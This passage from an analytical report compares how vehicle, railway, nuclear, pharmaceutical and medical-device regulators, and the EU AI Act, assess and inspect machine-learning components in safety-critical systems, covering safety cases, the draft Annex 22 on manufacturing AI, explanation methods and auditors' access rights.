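The United Nations has now made the safety case part of vehicle regulation. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle-rules forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both cover systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, whether or not a person has to be ready to take over.

The two texts have different legal force. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and binds a country only once that country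 writes it into its own law.

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises the manufacturer's duties. Throughout the vehicle's life, the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, meaning organised procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must also submit a safety case showing that the driving system presents no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". After launch it must store driving data and report critical events. The framework assumes that the software does not keep learning in the vehicle, so its models are frozen in that respect, like those EASA accepts.

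Under Regulation 185, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case, while the Global Technical Regulation provides for a designated assessor, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must also show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible, as UN News (2026) reports. Simulated miles are weak evidence if the simulator renders pedestrians more clearly than a camera would capture them.

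The rules rely more on these documents than on strict test methods and pass/fail limits, as a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session recorded in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the older regulation on lane-keeping already uses both approaches. Where a regulation gives a number, such as a minimum following distance, the vehicle passes or fails each test. For "soft" requirements, which have no fixed metric, the manufacturer describes how the system responds in the relevant scenarios, then argues from test results that the response is good enough.

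### Can anyone assess these safety cases?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported the Global Technical Regulation but told the US road-safety agency NHTSA that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed. It also pointed out that nobody has defined a careful human driver in measurable terms, and that the draft regulation did not state what qualifications auditors need, how often they should visit, or whether one country would accept another's audit. The draft also left open whether the safety case's independent reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate, as ISO 26262 does.

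The Alliance has an obvious interest in lighter oversight, but an auditor would need answers to these practical questions too. Its point about lawsuits is more troubling. US courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, and the Alliance asks that safety analyses not count as admissions. Engineers may hesitate to write down the weaknesses that a safety case exists to record if they lack this protection, but granting it could deprive an injured person of the best evidence of what the company knew. A compromise might protect the analysis itself but not a failure to act on it.

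In November 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles submitted a guidance and interpretation document that supplies some of the missing detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers the structure of safety cases and how to provide evidence for each requirement. A month earlier, Britain had listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that had no matching requirements.

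The hardest gap concerns end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the entire driving task, from camera images to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan raised three problems with these systems: limited visibility into how the model decides, difficulty reproducing its behaviour, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash because the log preserved the classifications and predicted paths that separate parts of the system passed to each other. An end-to-end model may produce no intermediate results like these, so a recorder could store all of the model's output and still not show whether the model had detected a pedestrian.

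In 2025 Britain and Germany warned that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*, 2025). The UN set up a working group in response. The group's draft reference document lists insufficient documentation and traceability among seven system-wide risks (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*). The group has asked for until June 2027 to finish the document, which will be guidance, not regulation.

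The Netherlands has proposed a different remedy, an audited AI management system covering data, training, testing and changes. Authorities would not have to design a test for every kind of model or reapprove every update, and auditors would focus on the organisation instead of the model. That is efficient when procedures are the problem, but the supplier that mislabelled the thick-walled castings had followed its labelling procedure exactly, so auditors would also need to recheck some of the labels.

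Monitoring vehicles on the road can catch some of the problems that approval misses. The European Commission tested warning indicators on driving recordings that included 1,402 crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, someone comparing the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly pick out the crash about 88% of the time. An authority could track an indicator like this across a fleet after a software update without knowing how the model works.

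In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule specifically covers automated driving systems. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. Possible topics include safety cases and safety management systems.

### Railways

Driverless metros have run for decades without machine learning, because fences and platform doors keep people off the track. A driverless train on an open line must detect a fallen tree or a person at a level crossing, and engineers know no good way to do this from camera images without machine learning.

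The railway software standard EN 50128 listed AI for fault correction as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4, using "AI" in the same narrow sense as IEC 61508. Its 2023 replacement, EN 50716, is still built around software that people specify and write, and has no full process for assuring a trained model. A supplier can apply EN 50716 to the code that runs a neural network, but needs another basis for assuring the data and training.

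EU law could allow learned obstacle detection on railways. Regulation 402/2013 applies when a company makes a significant change to the railway, and an independent body must assess how the company handled the risks. The company can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways: by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already accepted, or by estimating the risk explicitly. No such code covers learned obstacle detection, so the company would realistically have to use the second or third. For technical failures that could directly cause a fatal accident, the regulation's design target is at most 10⁻⁷ failures an hour if the accident would typically affect very few people, and 10⁻⁹ if it would affect many. Supporting even the 10⁻⁷ target by testing alone would take about 30 million failure-free hours, or more than three years with 1,000 trains running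 day and night.

Researchers have therefore combined several detectors. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022), Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte designed a train controller on paper and evaluated it against UL 4600, because the railway standards did not cover its AI. They concluded that freight trains and metros with this design could be certified. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska calculated the risk for slow freight trains with three independent modules, each containing two detection channels, and found the hazard rate acceptable under their assumptions.

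As with the foundry's second check, the result depends heavily on the modules being independent, and dense fog could blind several at once. An assessor should ask for tests in conditions that are bad for all of them, because testing each module separately cannot reveal a shared weakness.

The German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on the safety argument for a driverless regional train. A related paper, *Landscape of AI Safety Concerns* (2024), proposes listing the known problems with AI components, such as unrepresentative data, and showing that each is absent or under control. The list gives an assessor a checklist to start from, but the method is a research proposal that no railway authority has to accept.

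### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have been more cautious, and their main joint statement contains no binding requirements. In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends judging an AI system by how severe the consequences of its failure would be and how much it does without a person. It advises developers to start from existing nuclear engineering practice, pay attention to human factors, and manage the model throughout its life. The three regulators also doubt that developers can currently estimate an AI component's probability of failure reliably, so the design has to keep the plant safe when the component is wrong.

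A model that spots early wear in a pump's bearings would score low on both scales, since a false reading leads to an unnecessary inspection and the plant's ordinary protection stays in place. Both scores would be high for a model that alone decided when to shut down the reactor.

The binding rules predate machine learning. US regulations incorporate the standard IEEE 603-1991, which requires safety systems to work despite any single failure and to stay independent of the ordinary controls. A month after the joint paper, a review for the NRC by the Southwest Research Institute found gaps in the agency's guidance. Some of that guidance assumes that a person carries out an action. The main safety guide of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on instrumentation and control, SSG-39, dates from 2016 and sets out no process for training and assuring a learned model.

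Britain's approach to safety software suggests how a learned component might be accepted. The developer must show "production excellence", meaning that it followed good practice from specification to testing. People independent of the developer also carry out confidence-building measures, which can include statistical tests of the finished system. The developer must compensate for any weaknesses in production excellence, and a neural network would have a large one because nobody can trace its parameters to requirements.

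Statistical tests are more useful for nuclear plants than for aviation, because a shutdown function acts rarely. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. At ten minutes each, a single test rig would need about seven months. The simulator is the weak point, because it has to reproduce emergencies that no plant has ever had.

### Would a learned safety function be accepted?

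None of the three sectors bans learned components outright, and none makes an explanation of the model's individual outputs a condition of approval.

| Sector | Would it be accepted? | Evidence that would carry most weight | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Yes, as part of an approved driving system | Audited management system, safety case, scenario tests, data from the road | Regulation 185 where it applies, once in force; the ISO standards and UL 4600 only through law or contract |
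| Railways | Possibly, starting with obstacle detection on slow trains | Explicit risk estimate or comparison with an accepted system; proof that the channels fail independently | Regulation 402/2013 for significant changes in the EU |
| Nuclear plants | Unlikely as the only protection against a serious accident; more plausible with a conventional backup | Failure analysis, independent tests, a backup that works without the model | Licence conditions and national rules, such as IEEE 603 in the United States |

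The differences probably depend more on whether there is a workable alternative to AI than on attitudes to AI. A self-driving car cannot recognise pedestrians reliably without a learned component, so a regulator that refused all learned components would in effect ban self-driving cars. A reactor can shut down when a pressure gauge passes a limit. Any inspector can understand and test that mechanism, so a neural network would have to offer a large benefit to justify replacing it. Railways lie in between, because their signalling works well without AI but a driverless train on an open line needs something to watch the track.

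## What do rules for medicines manufacturing and medical devices ask for?

A draft rule for medicines factories, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, names SHAP, LIME and heat maps as explanation methods. It goes further than the main standards for cars, trains and reactors, none of which obliges a developer to use a particular method. The six-page annex would be added to the guide on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which inspectors apply when they visit medicines factories. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, a scheme through which medicines inspectorates in and outside the EU cooperate. The European Commission opened a consultation on it in July 2025. EU law obliges licensed manufacturers to follow the GMP guide, so the annex would carry more weight than most guidance on AI.

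The draft covers AI in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It supplements Annex 11, the 2011 GMP text on computerised systems, which does not deal with AI. The inspectors are also revising Annex 11. The new version would grow from 5 pages to 19, with sections on suppliers, access rights and audit trails, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025).

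### A camera that rejects vials

These factories use a close counterpart to the casting classifier, a camera that inspects vials of injectable medicine and rejects those with cracks, particles, wrong fill levels or missing stoppers. Gassenbauer (2025), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection*, reports that visible particles accounted for a third of US recall notices for sterile injectables between 2017 and 2021. In a 2023 survey of 172 manufacturing sites, about half still inspected vials by eye. Older cameras follow a "vision recipe", in which an engineer decides which features of an image indicate a defect, while in a learned model those features come from training.

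The table shows how some of the draft's clauses would apply to such a model.

| Subject | What the manufacturer should do | What an inspector could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (3.1) | Describe the task and all common and rare variations in the input, and have a process expert approve the description before testing | A list of vial sizes, glass colours and defects, including rare ones |
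| Subgroups (3.2) | Divide the inputs by characteristics such as site, equipment and type of defect | Separate results for cracks, fibres and glass particles on each filling line |
| Labels (5.3) | Verify the labels of the test data, for example through several experts or laboratory tests | Leak tests of the vials labelled "cracked" |
| Exclusions (5.5) | Document and justify any data removed from the test | The removed images and the reason for each removal |
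| Independence (6.1 to 6.5) | Keep the test data from the people who train the model, log every access, and record how often each set was used | The access log, and a list of the vials used in training |
| Changes (10.1 and 10.2) | Assess every change to the model, the system or the process, and detect unauthorised changes | The assessment from when the factory changed its glass supplier |
| Monitoring (10.3 and 10.4) | Check regularly that performance holds and that inputs stay within the intended use | Trends in the rejection rate and in image brightness |

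The independence rule also covers physical objects. A factory can photograph the same cracked vial many times, so a supplier could truthfully claim that the test images were new even if the model had been trained on other photographs of the same vials. The draft therefore rules out testing on vials used in training, unless the features are independent.

The manufacturer must have and review this documentation even if a supplier trained the model. A factory that buys a camera with built-in AI would therefore need a purchase contract that requires the supplier to provide these records.

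Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) describes a case that shows why subgroups matter. A drug company used an AI tool to grade the risk of incidents at its factories, and the quality team approved each grade. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. Incident descriptions from a packaging site contained none of the words the tool associated with danger, such as "sterile", so it graded every incident there as low or medium risk. Each grade looked plausible, and the company noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of results by site.

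However, the draft contains detailed rules for test data but none for the quality of training data, even though the Commission told the public that the annex emphasised training data quality, as RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reported. Under the draft, rechecking the test labels could reveal that a camera misses faint cracks, but no clause would entitle the inspector to find out who had labelled the training images. The foundry's inspector traced the missed crack by finding that out. Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) reports that many commenters on the draft asked for a section on training data and bias.

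### Matching the people it replaces

Clause 4.3 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau (2026) objects in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes. Vial inspection should be an exception, because Annex 1, the GMP text on sterile products, already requires automated inspection to perform at least as well as manual inspection. A factory that switches to a camera therefore has to know how well its inspectors perform.

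Suppose the factory's inspectors catch 90% of vials with a hairline crack under the seal. If the test set contains 20 such vials and the camera catches them all, a camera that only matched the inspectors would have had a 12% chance of doing the same. The factory needs 29 of these vials, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the camera catches at least 90%. The draft requires each subgroup to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but doesn't state a level, so the factory and the regulator's inspector may disagree about whether 20 is enough.

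In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) pointed out that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible. That could happen if a camera inspected vials at a production stage where nobody had inspected them before.

### Does it help to name SHAP, LIME and heat maps?

Under clause 8.1, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to a decision, such as a rejection. "Where applicable", the manufacturer should use feature attribution (such as SHAP or LIME) or visual tools such as heat maps. Clause 8.2 makes reviewing these features part of approving the test results.

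An inspector with no training in machine learning can therefore ask to see the heat maps, and ask who reviewed them and what the reviewer did about any that looked odd. If the camera had learned to reject products based on a batch code printed on the caps, much as the casting classifier learned to reject castings based on a mould number, a heat map centred on the code could alert the reviewer.

But a factory could satisfy both clauses without learning much. The draft gives reviewers no criterion for refusing approval, and it lets the manufacturer choose the method and the baseline, both of which can change the result. In the experiments with planted faults, reviewers seldom rejected a faulty model after seeing its explanations. The draft's example of a decision is a rejection, but the dangerous vials are the defective ones that the camera accepts.

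In a vial, an air bubble and a glass particle can look alike and occupy the same few pixels. If the network misclassifies a bubble as a particle, the heat map will still mark the spot a reviewer expects, because it shows where the network responded, not how it classified what was there. A heat map alone may therefore not identify a feature, which the draft's glossary defines as a pattern in the data.

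The clauses apply only to testing, so the annex would not require the factory to store a heat map, or even a confidence score, for each vial it inspects in production. An investigator who later found glass in a vial would have to rely on other records.

Industry has mostly not objected directly to the named methods. ISPE proposed changes to many clauses but none to these two. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug companies, suggests that "interpretability", meaning knowing what an output means in its context, might be enough. For the camera, staff would need to know what a score of 0.9 implies about a vial, but not why the network gave that score. Meeting this much weaker requirement would not reveal the camera that had learned the batch code.

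Naming the methods probably does more good than harm, provided that manufacturers follow up a suspicious heat map with an experiment, such as covering the batch code and counting how many decisions change. The draft's wording, "techniques like", leaves room for them to submit such a test alongside the heat maps, and an inspector would learn more from the test than from the maps.

### Undecided vials

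The draft also calls for a threshold on the model's confidence. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model report "undecided" instead of a prediction. In a batch of 50,000 vials, a camera whose model reported "undecided" for 2% would send 1,000 to human inspectors. Checking those at ten seconds each would take less than three hours, compared with nearly 140 for the whole batch. This protects patients only from errors the model would make with low confidence. A model trained on wrong labels can make errors with high confidence, and inspectors would never see those vials.

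Where a person makes the final decision, the manufacturer may test the model less, but clauses 3.3 and 10.5 require it to define the person's responsibility, monitor their performance as it would for any manual process, and keep records of their reviews. Pharmaceutical Online calls these human controls the harder part, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. One way to show this is to add vials with known defects to the batch and count how many the inspector catches. In the assembly-line study, operators looked at parts 82% less after AI was introduced, which suggests that factories should repeat this check regularly.

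### Which models the draft keeps out

The draft excludes three kinds of model from critical uses:

- **Models that keep learning.** A camera that adjusted itself after each batch would no longer be the one the factory had tested.
- **Models with probabilistic output.** These can give different answers to identical inputs.
- **Generative AI, including language models.** The draft treats this exclusion as a consequence of the first two.

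Like the casting classifier, a frozen camera model is not "probabilistic" in this sense. But the same vial can pass one inspection and fail the next because a bubble has moved or the vial has turned, which changes the image. An inspector checking the camera's consistency should therefore run the same vials several times, not only the same image files.

The need for identical output is a weak reason to exclude language models. Engineers can remove most of the variation by freezing a model and setting it always to choose the most likely next word, yet the draft would still exclude it by name. Drapeau also points out that drug companies already control processes that vary, such as biological assays, and gives better reasons for caution. A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A language model's account of its reasoning may not match how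 it produced its answer. A high probability for each word does not mean that the statement is true. If the model runs on a supplier's server, the supplier can change it without the manufacturer noticing. The draft already has clauses on independence, explanation, confidence and change control that address these problems, and applying them would exclude many language models without naming them.

For uses that are not critical, the draft allows language models if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

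### The consultation

The draft drew about 1,300 comments. Paris (2026), reporting from an April 2026 conference in *European GMP Regulations*, wrote that one of the main themes was that the annex should not prohibit whole technologies. ISPE wanted the annex to allow models that keep learning, models with probabilistic output and language models in critical uses, provided that manufacturers justify them and control the risks. It argued that risk is a matter of degree, but the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical without explaining what a "direct impact" is. That criticism is fair, since the whole scope of the annex depends on what "direct impact" means.

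ISPE also wanted the annex to state what manufacturers must achieve, not how to achieve it. This is reasonable for a list of performance measures but less so for records. ISPE suggested shortening the clause that lists what to keep after a test: the test data, the physical test objects where relevant, and the access logs. If a factory kept only a report, an outside engineer could not rerun the test.

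EMA has taken the objections seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' group, told Cell & Gene that the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact on quality and patients instead of by its type. On 30 June 2026 EMA held a public workshop, followed by a closed session of the drafting group. EMA's page for the event, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions to experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. EMA had invited academics, but the *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations, so the drafters may have heard more about how to permit these models than about when to prohibit them.

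No final version of Annex 22 or Annex 11 had appeared by 4 November 2026. The inspectors planned to send both to the Commission in the last quarter of the year, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The Commission would still have to publish them. Annex 11 may take longer, because its drafters had about 2,900 comments to work through and by April had only sorted them.

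### The FDA's approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed the drafting of Annex 22, but its own texts take a different approach. They focus on the evidence for a particular use and on planning for change, and none requires SHAP or a heat map for approval.

| Text | Role of explanation | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EU and PIC/S, draft Annex 22 | Names SHAP, LIME and heat maps for use during testing | Still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026 |
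| FDA, credibility of AI in drug decisions | Not one of the seven steps | Draft of January 2025, not final by August 2026 |
| FDA, predetermined change control plans for devices | Secondary to tests of each change | Final since December 2024, reissued in August 2025 |
| FDA and partners, transparency principles for devices | Share the model's logic when it is available | Published in June 2024, not binding |
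| FDA, AI-enabled device software | Part of describing the model and informing its users | Draft of January 2025, which IFPMA still listed as a draft in March 2026 |

The draft on drug decisions applies when a company uses AI to produce information for regulators about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first defines the question and the model's "context of use", then assesses the risk, plans how to show the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

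One of the FDA's examples is a camera that checks the fill level of every vial. If a laboratory also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, the decision relies less on the camera, so the company needs less evidence to justify using it. Annex 22 doesn't adjust the evidence required in this way, except that it allows less testing where a person makes the decision. But an inspector may find the FDA's draft harder to apply, because two companies with the same camera could agree to provide different evidence. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the agency received more than 100 comments, some asking who is responsible when a vendor supplies the model and how the framework treats generative AI.

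A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission to the FDA, but a company can have planned changes to a model authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Suppose a company wants to retrain its software for finding fractures in X-rays every year on images from new scanners. In the plan, it describes the changes, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release any version that follows the plan without a new submission. The plan may also cover updates that the software makes automatically, whereas Annex 22 rules out any critical use of models that keep learning.

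An auditor of such a plan should check how often the company has used its test images, because a pass means little if the company can retrain and test on the same images until a version passes. Annex 22 would complement the FDA's plan by requiring a record of how many times each set of test data was used. For medicines, IFPMA suggests that tools such as post-approval change management plans may emerge to deal with models that learn in use.

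The transparency principles, which the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators, concern what device makers tell doctors, patients and others about a product's purpose, performance and limits. They cover a model's logic only when it is available, so a maker can follow them even if nobody can explain how the device reaches its results. The draft on AI-enabled device software is more practical. It describes what to put in a submission, including where the data came from, how well the model works for different groups of patients and how the maker will monitor it after launch, and it contains an example of a model card. Lin and colleagues found that public summaries for 691 devices often lacked such details. In the EU, device makers also have duties under the AI Act.

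The FDA can act against a factory without AI-specific guidance. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the agency sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write specifications and master production records. The company's quality unit had not adequately reviewed these documents before they went into use. The FDA cited a long-standing rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving such documents, whether a person or AI drafted them.

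## What does the EU AI Act open to inspection?

The EU's AI Act applies across industries, unlike the rules for medicines or aircraft. It gives outsiders legal rights to see evidence about a high-risk AI system, including the instructions for use and, as a last resort, the trained model. For AI in regulated products, these rights start in August 2028, and many engineering components will fall outside them.

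### When an engineering component is high-risk

An AI component of a regulated product is high-risk if three conditions are met. The product must fall under one of the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as those on lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. That law must require an independent body, called a notified body, to assess the product, and the component must be a safety component. A neural network that shuts off a steam boiler's burner when the pressure becomes dangerous would qualify if the boiler is hazardous enough to require that assessment.

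Annex III lists uses of AI that are high-risk whatever the product. The use closest to engineering is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An example would be a neural network that closes valves to stop a water main from bursting.

In July 2026, EU Regulation 2026/1744 changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or quality control is excluded, but a further paragraph includes any such system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A model sold to save fuel could therefore be a safety component if a wrong setting could overheat the boiler. Its maker might argue that an ordinary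 relief valve would open first, so the model's failure alone endangers nobody. The definition does not settle whether such a backup should be taken into account.

The casting classifier is probably not high-risk. It inspects pump housings but is not built into the pump, so the product it belongs to is the X-ray station. If the station counts as machinery, most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Most of the Act also does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, which are in Section B of Annex I. Their own rules must take the Act's requirements into account, as EASA's proposals do for aviation.

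### Who may see what

| Party | What it may see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Instructions for use | None |
| Manufacturer that builds in a bought model | Information and technical access set out in a written agreement with the supplier | Does not cover free open-source components, except general-purpose models |
| Notified body | Technical documentation, data sets, results of further tests, the provider's premises | Data only where relevant and necessary |
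| Notified body, as a last resort | The trained model and its relevant parameters | A reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
| Market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules after sale | Technical documentation and data sets | Only where relevant and necessary |
| Market surveillance authority, as a last resort | Source code | A reasoned request, when the code is necessary and other checks have failed or run out |
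| Person affected by a decision | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Most Annex III uses, but not infrastructure |

Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer or manufacturer, to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, beginning with the system's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other hardware and software. The section on design, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the system's "general logic", the reasons for key design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters". An engineer can easily describe the relevance of four constants in a formula, but not that of a million weights in a neural network. A supplier might instead describe how the inputs influence the output, perhaps with a SHAP summary, but the annex does not require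 one. The annex also covers labelling procedures and test reports, which would be more useful for finding a fault like the one behind the missed crack.

The documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, so a customer has no general right to read it. Small and mid-sized companies may provide it on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

A manufacturer that buys in a model is better placed to inspect it than an ordinary customer. The boiler maker and the supplier of its network must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide, so that the boiler maker can comply with the Act. Regulation 2026/1744 made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It also covers a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless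 it had clearly ruled out such a change.

### Outcomes instead of methods

Deployers get the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to include the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that affect it, and the measures for human oversight. If the boiler maker knows that the network becomes less accurate as a pressure sensor ages, it has to disclose this.

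The same article requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Under Article 14, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee the system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, and "correctly interpret" it.

Unlike the draft Annex 22 for medicines, neither article names an explanation method such as SHAP or heat maps. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a system without an explanation function can comply. The European Commission acknowledges in its overview, *AI Act*, that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision.

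The Act sensibly doesn't prescribe explanation methods, since several popular ones perform poorly when researchers plant faults in a model. But without a measure, it is hard to assess whether a system is "sufficiently" transparent. A notified body can supply one because it may require further tests. It could ask the boiler maker to show 20 operators ten alarms each, some of them false, and count how often they respond correctly. That would be better evidence that operators can interpret the output than a heat map in the manual.

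### What a notified body can examine

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the order in which a notified body gets access to an AI system. The body starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant, also gets "full access" to the training, validation and test data. It can ask the provider for more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It can ask for the trained model only when all other reasonable means have failed, and trade-secret law still applies.

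This order would have worked well for the casting classifier, had these rules applied to it. Of the 900 images of thick-walled castings labelled "sound", 70 showed cracks. A notified body that rechecked 50 of the 900 at random, with the contrast turned up, would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one wrong label, whereas examining the parameters might have revealed nothing. If the training data fail to meet the Act's requirements, the notified body must give its reasons for rejecting them, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

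The order works less well for a language model with a hidden flaw, because documents and ordinary tests might not give the notified body grounds to make a reasoned request for access to the model. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit, so they would presumably want that access much earlier.

For regulated products, the notified body uses these powers within the product's usual assessment procedure. Regulation 2026/1744 extended them to the provider's quality management system, which adds access to premises and periodic audits. Infrastructure gets less scrutiny before use because, of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently involve a notified body. The provider of the water-main network would therefore check its own compliance.

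### What an authority can examine after sale

The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives a market surveillance authority full access to the documentation and data it needs. The authority can see the source code only if that is necessary to assess compliance and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Access to the source code may reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on the parameters rather than the code. Unlike Annex VII, Article 74 does not mention the trained model or its parameters. An authority investigating a burst boiler could argue that the parameters are part of the source code. It could also use general market surveillance law, which allows it to obtain samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. With a sample boiler controller and the test data, its engineers could check the claimed accuracy without reading any code.

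### How far the right to an explanation reaches

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, but it covers few engineering uses. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to decisions that the deployer based on a system listed in Annex III and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It excludes critical infrastructure, which according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* includes safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and utilities. The right doesn't cover AI in regulated products either, unless the use also appears in Annex III.

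Someone scalded by the boiler therefore has no right under Article 86 to learn why the network left the burner on. A factory worker might have a right to an explanation if the company used AI to assign shifts or assess performance, because Annex III covers worker management. If a fatigue monitor led a manager to take the worker off a better-paid night shift, the worker could ask what role the monitor played and what the main elements of the decision were. The manager could probably answer with the fatigue score, the threshold and the company's policy, without explaining how the model computed the score.

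The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc takes this to refer mainly to data protection law, which gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions.

### The timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed both dates because standards and national authorities were not ready.

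| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product rules can replace parts of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that already assess regulated products to apply for designation under the Act |
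| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to regulated products; equivalent rules for machinery are due to apply |

Many systems will remain exempt after these dates. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a boiler maker that sold its first AI controller in July 2028 could still sell the same model in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

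This exemption particularly suits frozen models, and gives their makers a reason not to change them. If the boiler maker found wrong labels in its training data, retraining on corrected labels would make the controller safer. But if retraining counted as a significant change, the controller would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. The regulation does not specify whether it counts. Guidance that let providers correct safety faults without losing the exemption would remove this incentive, but would also let old systems avoid full assessment for longer.

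### Why machinery has its own route

Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's main requirements therefore no longer apply directly to systems such as an AI that stops a factory robot when someone comes too close. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. These delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

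Supporters of the changes wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) lists removing this overlap among the main results of the changes, which passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. A robot maker could follow one set of requirements and go through one assessment. Until AI standards for machinery exist, it can also rely on those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime.

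The European Trade Union Confederation objects to moving machinery out of Section A. One concern is that the AI Act's requirements for machinery, which would have applied automatically in August 2028, now depend on the Commission finishing its work on time.

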